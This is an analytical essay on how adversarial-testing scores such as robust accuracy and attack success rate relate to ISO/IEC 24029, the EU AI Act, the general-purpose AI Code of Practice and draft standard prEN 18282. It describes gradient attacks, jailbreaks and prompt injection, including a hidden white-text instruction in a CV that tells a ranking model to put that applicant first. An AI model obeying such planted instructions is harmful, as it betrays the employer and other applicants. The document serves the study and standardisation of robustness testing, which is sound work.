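# Adversarial Testing Results as a Basis for Machine-Learning Standards and Risk Frameworks

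## What adversarial testing measures and how standards use measurements

Adversarial testing uses inputs that someone has searched for or built to make a machine-learning system fail. An ordinary test counts the system's errors on the kind of inputs it will meet in use, while an adversarial test counts how often a deliberate search for errors succeeds. Researchers run adversarial tests on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and on language models and the products that companies build around them. Standards bodies and lawmakers are interested in the results because they need numbers to set pass marks and risk classes. Whether these numbers are suitable for that purpose depends on what they measure and on what a standard requires of a measurement.

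### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, scores each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Anyone who has the model can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would lower the score of the right answer. If they shift every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, the small effects add up, and the answer may change while the picture looks the same to a person. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, makes this change in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating after each one and bringing the image back within the permitted change whenever a step exceeds it. It is slower but usually finds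 more errors.

The tester has to fix the permitted change in advance. This limit is the perturbation budget, and its usual symbol is ε. For images the common rule is that no single pixel value may move by more than ε:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a pixel value in the original image and x′ᵢ is the same value after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used to compare models, a standard budget is 8/255. This means each value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

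The budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder to get. Some attackers have the whole model, while others see only its outputs. HopSkipJump, an attack listed in the glossary of HEART (an open-source Python library for testing models under attack), needs only the labels that the model returns. A person who sticks tape on a road sign completely changes a few patches of the image and leaves the rest alone. A budget that allows only a small change to each pixel does not describe that attack, so a good score within the budget is not evidence that the model can withstand it.

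### Three numbers from one test

For example, a classifier might label 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. If an attack within the budget then flips 430 of those 950 to a wrong answer, and the 50 initial errors stay wrong, 520 correct answers remain.

Robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs the classifier still gets right under attack, is 520 out of 1,000, or 52%. The performance drop, the difference between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, is 95 minus 52, or 43 percentage points. The attack success rate is 430 out of the 950 images first classified correctly, or 45.3%. A second, weaker classifier shows why the choice of measure for a standard matters. Suppose it gets only 600 images right before the attack, and the same attack flips 80 of them.

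| Measure | Calculation | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | right before the attack ÷ all images | 95% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | right under attack ÷ all images | 52% | 52% |
| Performance drop | ordinary minus robust accuracy | 43 points | 8 points |
| Attack success rate | flipped ÷ right before the attack | 45.3% | 13.3% |

Both would meet a standard that required a robust accuracy of at least 50%. Only the second would meet one that capped the attack success rate at 20%, although it is no more accurate under attack and far less accurate otherwise. A program that gives the same answer to every picture would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible result under that rule.

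If C is ordinary accuracy and S is the attack success rate over images first classified correctly, then robust accuracy is C × (1 − S) and the drop in accuracy is C × S. Any one of S, robust accuracy and the drop is enough to calculate the other two, but only if C is also known. One HEART metric therefore returns ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy and average perturbation size together.

Toolkits also use the name "adversarial accuracy" for different metrics. In HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, "robust" performance covers all samples and "adversarial" performance covers only those that the model got right before the attack. By that definition, the first classifier's adversarial accuracy is 520 out of 950, or 54.7%. Other toolkits divide by all 1,000 images and get 52%. HEART's developers also advise testers to report performance as a function of attack effort, such as the size of the perturbation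 or the number of queries to the model. The 52% is then one point on a curve that starts at 95% when ε is zero. The true curve never rises as ε grows, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one allows.

With language models the tester writes or generates text, and there is usually no natural ε. The attack may be a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model past its safety rules, or a prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in the input or in retrieved data to divert the model from its task. Testing in which people or programs play the attacker against a whole system is called red teaming. The usual score is again the attack success rate, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes as standard across the literature. The denominator needs even more care here, because the rate can correctly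 be calculated per attempt or per request. If each attempt at a forbidden request has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, and the tester tries each request ten times, the rate is 10% per attempt but 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, per request, because one success is enough.

### What force a standard has

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard gains legal force when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislator attaches legal consequences to it.

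Standards bodies also publish documents that look much like standards but have a more limited role. A technical report from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, provides information such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. It contains no requirements, so product compliance cannot be judged against it. An international standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results; it may be a test method, a code of practice or a management system. ISO also issues technical specifications for work that is still developing or on which experts cannot yet agree, hoping to turn them into full standards later. The distinction between providing information and setting requirements also applies in Europe. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a draft European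 technical report that contains no guidance or requirements and gives no legal advantage to a company that reads it.

A harmonised standard has the most legal force of these. The European Commission asks one or more of the European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard in support of an EU law. The organisations have a month to accept or refuse. When the text is ready, they and the Commission check it against the request. If it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means the law assumes that it meets those requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not conform. Following the standard is voluntary,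 but a provider who doesn't follow it has to show that the product meets the requirements without the help of this presumption.

The content of a harmonised standard matters because a product that passes the standard's robustness test is presumed to comply with the law, even if the test is weak.

The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and it treats the code as a practical tool much like a standard. But only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

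### Testing a model and testing a product

A standard sets requirements, and someone has to show that a given product meets them. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. Depending on the rules for the product, the provider or an outside body may carry out the assessment. The work of outside bodies includes testing, certification and inspection, and a "notified body" is one that a state has formally notified under EU law.

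This procedure evaluates a system, whereas the 1,000-image test evaluates a model. Recital 97 of the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, explains that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. This distinction is harder to make in practice. Laws such as the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers different duties, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the problems that arise when lawyers and engineers apply the older definitions to large language models.

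A product can be more or less secure than its model's score suggests. If the classifier with 52% robust accuracy runs in a sorting machine in a locked factory, with a scale that checks each item's weight, an attacker may have no way to alter the pixels and little to gain from a wrong label. If a language model that resists every jailbreak in a test is built into an assistant that reads incoming email, strangers can send it instructions, which is a weakness the test didn't cover. A model score is therefore evidence about one component, and an assessor who uses it to judge a product has to know what surrounds that component.

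### Requirements on the process and requirements on the result

Some standards, such as EN 18286, tell an organisation how to work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, and as a framework for governance, life-cycle control, documentation and consistency. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect under the Act on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development later that month. Robustness is a separate item in the Commission's request. Two providers could both run a sound quality management system, with good records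 of their tests and their responses to them, even if one provider's classifier keeps 52% of its answers under attack and the other's keeps 5%.

Other standards set a result that the product must achieve. The European standard EN 16156, for example, addresses the risk that a cigarette left burning on a sofa will start a fire (Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, lists the 2024 revision). Testers lay lit cigarettes on layers of filter paper, and no more than a quarter of the sample may burn along their whole length. The maker may use any paper, tobacco and factory process, as long as the cigarettes meet this limit.

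A standard may also prescribe a method of measurement but let the manufacturer or customer set the acceptance threshold, the value that a system must reach to pass. Readers can therefore compare texts by whether they require adversarial testing, which metric they name, whether they set a threshold, and who judges the result. For ignition, the cigarette standard specifies the test, metric and threshold with little room for argument.

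### Four properties that a pass mark needs

The cigarette test works as a pass/fail standard because its underlying measurement has certain properties. It is fair to judge robust accuracy or an attack success rate by whether it has the same properties.

The measurement has to be repeatable, so that two laboratories testing the same product get nearly the same number. If a laboratory measures a robust accuracy of 52% on 1,000 randomly drawn images, the margin of error is about three points either way (95% confidence). A second laboratory with a fresh draw could therefore report 49% and fail the system against a pass mark of 50%. Using 10,000 images cuts the margin to about one point. A fixed set of images removes this variation, but then the manufacturer can tune the product to the set. Results also vary because many attacks start from a random point and many language models give different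 answers to the same prompt.

A measurement used in a standard has to be comparable between products. Cigarette tests, for example, burn every cigarette on the same kind of paper. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers used the same threat model, similar targets, the same denominator and the same rule for what counts as a success. Two teams that both report a rate for "jailbreaks" may have counted different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They borrow from measurement theory in the social sciences, where a measurement is valid only if it captures what it is meant to capture.

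The measurement has to be stable as attacks improve. This is easier for the cigarette, because nobody is redesigning filter paper to defeat it. The attack in the worked example found 430 images that it could flip, but it did not establish that the other 520 are safe, which would take a mathematical proof for each image. So 52% is an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy on those images and within that budget. If a better attack next year flips another 100, the score falls to 42%, and a classifier that passed at 50% now fails even though its parameters haven't changed. A standards body could specify one particular attack and keep it for years. That would help with repeatability and comparison, but every developer would know exactly which attack to defend against. Researchers prefer an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but an attack tailored to each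 product is hard to hold constant between products. Some tension between these properties seems unavoidable.

Last, the number has to be related to harm in use. The cigarette test relies on the assumption that a cigarette that goes out on filter paper is more likely to go out on a mattress, which can be checked against fire statistics. The classifier's 52% doesn't measure how often anyone will attack, whether a real attacker can make the changes that the budget allows, or how much harm a wrong label does. A program that sorts holiday photographs and one that sorts medicines could have the same score. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so any method that turns a robustness score into a risk class has to get at least part of both from other sources.

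## The ISO/IEC standards on neural-network robustness

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the layered models behind today's image classifiers and language models. Part 1 is a technical report from 2021, and Part 2 is a 2023 standard on using mathematical proof to assess robustness. Part 3, on statistical testing, is the closest to the adversarial tests that researchers run, but it is still a draft.

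### The two published parts

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is a 31-page overview of ways to assess robustness, which it defines as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

The report sorts assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods, such as the 1,000-image test, run the system on a chosen dataset and calculate a score that another tester can reproduce. Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on observation and expert judgement, so a second team may not reach the same result. Each group covers a different aspect of robustness, and evaluators usually combine them.

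The report also sets out a typical six-step workflow. The organisation states its robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcomes, interprets them, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, the organisation goes back to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This is sensible during development, when early tests often measure the wrong thing, but it makes the workflow a weak basis for a pass mark, because a developer whose system fails could choose another metric and try again.

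The ISO/IEC report calls adversarial examples built-in errors of deep neural networks, says they are not simple to fix, and adds that the known defences work only to a certain degree. It also warns that testers are unlikely to try enough different inputs to guarantee anything about a system's performance. It describes a pass-or-fail test that compares a system's performance on a reference dataset with its performance under changed conditions. The system counts as robust if the drop is "sufficiently low", but the report gives no figure for this and treats the evaluation as specific to each case.

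Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard and deals only with formal methods, which produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Most of these proofs are local. For a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car, a developer might try to prove that the label stays the same under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A successful proof covers only that photograph. A global property would cover all possible inputs, but developers find it harder to specify, especially for images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

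The standard also has rules for comparing networks by their stability, the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes. The networks must perform the same task, and the developer must check the same objective over the same range of inputs. If testers applied these rules to attack results, they could not rank a classifier that scores 60% with ε at 4/255 above one that scores 52% at 8/255, because the two tests allow changes of different sizes. Under Part 2, the developer decides how large a change the network must withstand.

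GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI for drones, self-driving vehicles and 5G equipment, has tried to find out which standards are useful to engineers in this position. For *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 734 published documents and 152 drafts from five international and European committees. They screened the titles for subjects such as robustness and cybersecurity and then read the scope statements, which left 28 published documents and 19 drafts. From the 28, they chose Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 for in-depth analysis because both directly address neural-network robustness in safety-critical systems.

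This is evidence that the two parts are relevant, but the reviewers selected documents by title, scope and expert opinion and did not test whether following them makes a system more robust. The reviewers may also have had few alternatives, since many of the other 26 documents deal with data quality, terminology, encryption or AI security in general. Mavroyiannos and colleagues expect the two parts to help the project develop evaluation criteria and certification frameworks. Neither part sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet, so the project would have to set its own. The reviewers also shortlisted four drafts that the project might influence. Part 3 was not among them, although GuardAI plans to attack its own models and report how they perform.

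### The draft of Part 3

ISO does not appear to have published Part 3, so its rules are only proposals for now. Work on it began on 22 August 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The full draft from ISO/IEC (2025) is dated 8 December 2025 and includes a warning that the text may still change. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, ISS, gives 28 April 2026 as the close of voting. ISO's own catalogue still listed the project at that stage in June, and StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* still listed a draft in September.

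ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Part 3 contains many of both, covering the system from initial planning to retirement.

At inception, before building the system, the organisation must specify and document its robustness objectives and the metrics it will use. It must also describe the system's domain, meaning the range of inputs it is meant to handle, and identify the perturbations, or changes to the input, that the system should withstand. ISO/IEC recommends working from the top down at this stage. A team building a self-driving car, for example, would divide the driving environment into weather, lighting and road conditions and derive perturbations from each. Later, the team can also work from the bottom up, starting with failures it has observed in the field.

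The organisation must then set an acceptance threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing, taking account of the task, domain, use case, existing knowledge and good practice. This solves much of the problem in the 2021 workflow, because a developer can no longer choose the threshold after seeing the result.

An organisation can still choose a threshold to fit its early results. If it sets none at inception, it must define one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A team could measure a drop of 43 points in an early trial, set a limit of 45, and still have fixed its threshold before the formal assessment. The main safeguard against this is the written justification, whose value depends on who reads it.

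During verification and validation, the organisation tests the network against the thresholds. It must consider each perturbation separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. It must also evaluate each part of the domain against that part's own threshold, which can change the verdict. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test images show daylight scenes and 200 show night scenes, and the attack flips 288 of the daylight images and 142 of the night images. The overall drop is 43 points, but it is 36 points by day and 71 by night. The system would pass a limit of 45 points for the whole set, but fail if the same limit applied to each part. However, the organisation also chooses the limits for each part, and the system would pass if it set the night limit at 75 points and kept the daylight limit at 45.

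The draft's rules also apply after the network is released. ISO/IEC recommends checking that the network still meets the thresholds after changes such as storing its parameters with less numerical precision so that it can run on a phone. While the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent how people use it and test the system against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. If the network continues to learn, the organisation must assess each update on both the old and the new data. These checks are better suited to gradual changes, such as a new camera or a different group of customers, than to attacks, because an ordinary month's data may not contain any attacks.

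If the organisation plans a re-evaluation, for example halfway through the system's life, it must repeat the original verification and document how the network and its domain have changed. For an adversarial test, repeating the original attack keeps the results comparable but misses any attack methods developed since. The organisation also has a general duty to identify risks to robustness that arise in use, which presumably include stronger attacks. But the re-evaluation clause doesn't require a new attack, so an organisation could read it as permission to repeat only the old one. When the system retires, ISO/IEC recommends a final assessment, mainly to help whoever designs its replacement.

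### Five methods of assessment

Part 3 describes five ways to assess robustness. Three of them, performance drop, targeted tests and statistical reliability, lead to a pass or a fail. For the other two, separability and curvature, ISO/IEC recommends comparing models and advises against using the result alone as an absolute assessment.

The performance drop is measured as in the 1,000-image example, but it can have causes other than an attack, such as power-line noise in a heart recording or a different accent in speech. The system counts as robust to a given cause if the drop is below the threshold.

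In a targeted test, the tester makes a specific change to the input and measures how often the system responds wrongly. To test a language system's response to typing errors, a program can swap neighbouring letters at random and check whether the output changes. The tester can also add a positive phrase to a review and check that the system doesn't become much less confident that the review is positive. Such tests take little work because the tester only compares two outputs and doesn't have to label the correct answers first. Again, the system passes if its failure rate is below the threshold.

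Statistical reliability methods estimate the probability that a perturbation will make the system violate a robustness property. The organisation sets a critical probability beforehand, and the system passes if the estimate is lower. Failures may be too rare for simple sampling to find, so multi-level splitting approaches them in stages. If one sample in 100 reaches a first level of difficulty, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those produces a failure, the estimated probability is one in a million.

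A probability of this kind is useful for random faults such as sensor noise, but less useful for attacks. Random noise may produce a failure once in a million tries, while an attacker who calculates which way to change each pixel may find the same failure in a few steps. A system can therefore have a very low failure probability and poor robust accuracy at the same budget.

Under the same heading, ISO/IEC describes two measures of a model's uncertainty. Shannon entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the answers vary when the network is run several times with different parts switched off. By both measures, a confident, steady model counts as more robust. This is doubtful for adversarial testing, because an attack can make a model highly confident in a wrong answer.

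Separability methods start from the distance between an input and the nearest point where the network's answer changes. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, and L is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the input changes near the image. Then:

smallest change that alters the answer ≥ m ÷ L

With m = 2 and L = 80, no change below 0.025 can alter the answer. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so this image might not withstand an attack at that budget. Testers usually don't know L. In the draft's example method, they estimate it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If they estimate 50 when the true value is 80, the calculated bound rises to 0.04 and the image wrongly appears safe. A method with such errors may still rank two networks correctly, so there is good reason to limit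 it to comparisons.

Curvature analysis assumes that a robust network maps its inputs to a simpler, flatter surface of outputs. The tester measures how strongly that surface bends. A lower value suggests a more robust network, but it would be hard to set a threshold for an acceptable product.

### The clause on adversarial robustness

Part 3's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. According to the clause, testers can calculate the misclassification rate for inputs that an attack may change by up to a fixed maximum, called the perturbation budget. The clause names two standard attacks, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the slower, many-step projected gradient descent (PGD). It also lists a technique from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers normally study the internal workings of networks rather than attack them.

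The draft uses the word "can", so an organisation doesn't have to run either attack. Elsewhere it counts adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use. For a German speech recogniser, background noise is an in-domain condition, but Austrian German is outside the domain. Adversarial examples are therefore among the conditions a system may meet in normal use. But the organisation decides which unusual conditions to assess, and nothing in the draft requires it to include attacks. It must document the conditions it chose, so a careful reader could notice that attacks were left out.

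An organisation that does run an attack can also choose how strong to make it. The clause doesn't specify ε or the number of PGD steps, and it doesn't require an adaptive attack. Weak attacks find fewer errors and so give better scores. The draft does require organisations to document any algorithm they use to transform test data, so a customer who sees the documentation could find out that the testers used only FGSM.

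ISO/IEC also accepts organisational measures outside the network, such as handing control to a human operator when the system detects a perturbation. An assessor may then test the detector instead of the network's answers. Testing only the detector's response to natural perturbations is reasonable for fog or a dirty lens, but an attacker can look for inputs that both cause network errors and evade the detector, so the detector needs an adversarial test as well.

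The clause suits images better than text, which has no obvious equivalent of a fixed maximum change. For language models, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a technical specification on red teaming, may prove more relevant. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it at the stage where a new project enters the work programme.

### The draft applied to 1,000 images

The first classifier in the 1,000-image example has a performance drop of 43 points. It passes if the organisation permits a drop of up to 45 points, but fails if the limit is 40. The draft does not specify a limit.

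Sampling error makes both verdicts uncertain. The margin of about three points also applies to the drop, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 46 points. The draft's rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and makes no allowance for sampling error. ISO/IEC's 2021 report, by contrast, called for an appropriate statistical test before a decision.

The choice of attack has a larger effect. If the testers had used only FGSM and it had flipped 300 images instead of 430, the drop would have been 30 points, and the system would have met the stricter limit of 40.

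Another problem is that the adversarial clause is ambiguous about which images the misclassification rate covers. It refers to "the input samples", which probably means all 1,000 images, but a laboratory could defend counting only the 950 that the classifier got right before the attack. The rate is 48% over all the images and 45.3% over the 950, where it equals the attack success rate. With a limit of 47%, the system would fail under the first reading and pass under the second.

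A limit on the drop alone would also favour the weaker classifier from the same example, which starts at 60% and loses only 8 points. This follows from the definition of robustness as *maintaining* a level of performance, however low.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers the level of accuracy separately. It sets out a quality model for AI systems, a structured list of properties that a buyer or developer can specify and evaluate, and extends the general software model in ISO/IEC 25010. Robustness comes under reliability, while giving the right answers comes under functional suitability, as "functional correctness". arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary from a software-architecture project, explains that ISO/IEC had to modify the definition of functional correctness because AI systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. An organisation that uses the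 whole model would therefore set a threshold for ordinary accuracy alongside the permitted drop, and the 60% classifier could fail the accuracy threshold.

The quality model lists properties for the organisation to consider. The organisation needs a companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, for ways to measure them. ISO is turning that document from a technical specification into a standard with a set of quality measures, and is also preparing a second edition of ISO/IEC 25059.

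### Who should choose the figure

| Document | Adversarial testing | Metric | Pass mark | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (2021 report) | An option for test data | Many listed, none prescribed | None | The organisation; stakeholders may approve the criteria |
| Part 2 (2023 standard) | Not required; the developer seeks a proof | Whether a stated property holds | None; the developer states the property | The developer |
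| Part 3 (2025 draft) | Optional | Misclassification rate, performance drop or failure rate | Set by the organisation before the test | The organisation |

There is a good case for leaving the pass mark open. The series covers networks that process speech, images, text and tabular data, and no single permitted drop in performance would make sense for all of them. Attacks also improve, so a limit that was demanding when the committee set it could later become impossible to meet. People who work in a sector know more about the likely harm than an international committee does, and they can write a vertical standard (one for a single sector or use) that takes its procedure from Part 3 and adds a pass mark.

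The argument against this is that the organisation choosing the figure usually wants its system to pass. If two suppliers sell the same classifier, one might permit a drop of 40 points and have to report a failure. The other might permit 45 and be able to describe its product as robust under the standard, so the more cautious supplier is worse off. The reference to existing knowledge and good practice would restrain the less cautious supplier only if its sector had an accepted figure, and the draft doesn't name any. An outside assessor could check that the supplier set the limit in advance and gave reasons for it, but would have little basis for saying that 45 is wrong.

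The argument for flexibility is convincing for the acceptance threshold but much less so for the test conditions. ISO/IEC could leave the permitted drop to each sector and still require every organisation to state ε, the attack and its number of steps, the number of inputs, and the denominator. The draft already recommends describing each perturbation's type and intensity, and requires a record of the algorithms. Requiring the rest would add little work for suppliers, since they need these details to run the test. A buyer could then see whether two suppliers' results came from the same test and apply its own limit.

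## European law and its draft standards on robustness and cybersecurity

ISO/IEC lets each organisation decide whether to attack its own neural network and how large a loss of performance to accept. The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to the same decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must make them robust and secure, and the Act relies on harmonised standards to turn these duties into requirements that an engineer can test. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards. Its draft on cybersecurity, which covers adversarial examples, went out for comment in May 2026, but the committee appears to have restarted its work on robustness in August.

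### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires providers to give high-risk systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep their performance consistent throughout their life. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against a list of AI-specific attacks, including adversarial examples.

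Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applications. Paragraph 4 covers faults, such as the model skipping half of a CV because the layout is unusual. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, such as an applicant hiding a line of white text that tells the model to put their CV first. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) make the same distinction in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, matching paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. In EU law, then, a robust accuracy of 52% is, despite its name, mainly evidence about cybersecurity.

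Article 15 does not name an attack, a metric or a minimum score. It doesn't mention adversarial testing either, so a provider could rely on other evidence, although it would be hard to show that a language model resists hidden instructions without testing it on some. The article requires resilience to faults to be as high as possible, while measures against attacks need only suit the circumstances and the risks. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but it omits cybersecurity and so, on a strict reading, adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to help the people who must settle such questions in standards, guidelines and benchmarks.

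Articles 9 and 13 fill part of the gap. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a similar rule, and both let the provider choose the thresholds. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A buyer could therefore expect some account of the test results there, but the article doesn't require the provider to state the perturbation budget or the attack, and a score means little without them.

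For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. For biometric systems, it may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Public authorities can inspect a system once it is on the market, but without a standard they would have to argue case by case about what level of robustness and cybersecurity was appropriate.

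### How a system becomes high-risk

A robustness score has almost no influence on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act. A system can qualify in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. It can also qualify through a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

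A system that ranks job applications is high-risk because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, but a travel website's system that uses the same model to summarise hotel reviews is not. Both classifications stay the same whether hidden instructions work on the model 5% or 60% of the time. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this argument also depends on the task, and providers can't use it for a system that profiles people.

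The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, ties the product route more closely to purpose. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that serve only convenience, automation or efficiency do not have a safety function, and being built into a regulated product is not enough to give them one. Under the Act's original definition, a component could also qualify because its failure would endanger people or property. Even that test depends on the consequences of failure, whereas a robustness score measures how easily someone can make the component fail.

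Classifying systems by use rather than by test score prevents a provider from leaving the high-risk class, and escaping its duties, by designing an easy test and doing well in it. The drawback is that a fragile system outside the listed uses stays outside the class, however badly it performs under attack. The Commission can add uses to Annex III and must consider evidence of harm, among other things, when doing so. A pattern of failures could therefore eventually change the class of a whole kind of system. For an individual product, test scores are used later, as evidence that the provider has met Articles 9 and 15.

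### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 is the only article in the Act that explicitly requires adversarial testing. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including the results of capability tests. The classification doesn't depend on how well a model resists attack.

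Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. No harmonised standard contains such protocols, and European Parliament Research noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested such a standard.

For now, the detail comes from the Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security asks the companies that sign it to evaluate each systemic risk with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The methods it suggests include red teaming, benchmarks, and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Evaluators have to work as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, because a model may refuse a clumsy request but comply with a skilful one. Companies must also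 check whether anyone can get around their safeguards, for example with a jailbreak.

Unlike the 1,000-image test, these tests check whether a model has a particular ability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon. A single convincing success may therefore matter more than the average over a thousand attempts. For this reason, the code calls for companies to define tiers of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and to decide which tiers are acceptable. It also calls for a safety margin, which makes sense because failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

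Companies still write their own tiers, just as organisations set their own thresholds under ISO/IEC's draft, but under the code other people see their reasoning. The code often requires independent outside evaluators, and companies must report their evaluations and decisions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can compare what several companies have treated as acceptable, which a customer reading one supplier's documents cannot do.

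### The cybersecurity draft

JTC 21 wrote prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to support Article 15(5). Under the draft, the provider first describes the system and its surroundings, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. For most kinds of attack, the draft sorts the measures under the Act's headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

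The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. This definition suits a test with a pixel budget but not tape on a road sign, which would fall under "model evasion", which the draft defines without any limit on size. The draft also defines two kinds of prompt injection, one using instructions that the attacker gives the system directly and the other using instructions in material that the system later reads, such as the applicant's white text.

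Clause 11 deals with verification and testing. Its subclauses on adversarial testing cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Further subclauses cover composite and red-team testing, and acceptance criteria. JTC 21 covers the subject at much greater length than ISO/IEC, whose clause is two sentences long. The heading on attacker knowledge is especially welcome because two scores are comparable only if the testers assumed the same attacker.

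According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The standard may set numerical criteria itself, or it may only require the provider to set criteria that others can check. The layout suggests the second, because the subclause on acceptance criteria and the next clause, on documentation, both start on page 39. Less than a page on acceptance criteria, in a standard that covers high-risk systems of every kind, leaves little room for separate pass marks for each kind. The draft also has no normative references, the documents whose content a standard makes binding, so it doesn't import its test methods or limits from the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

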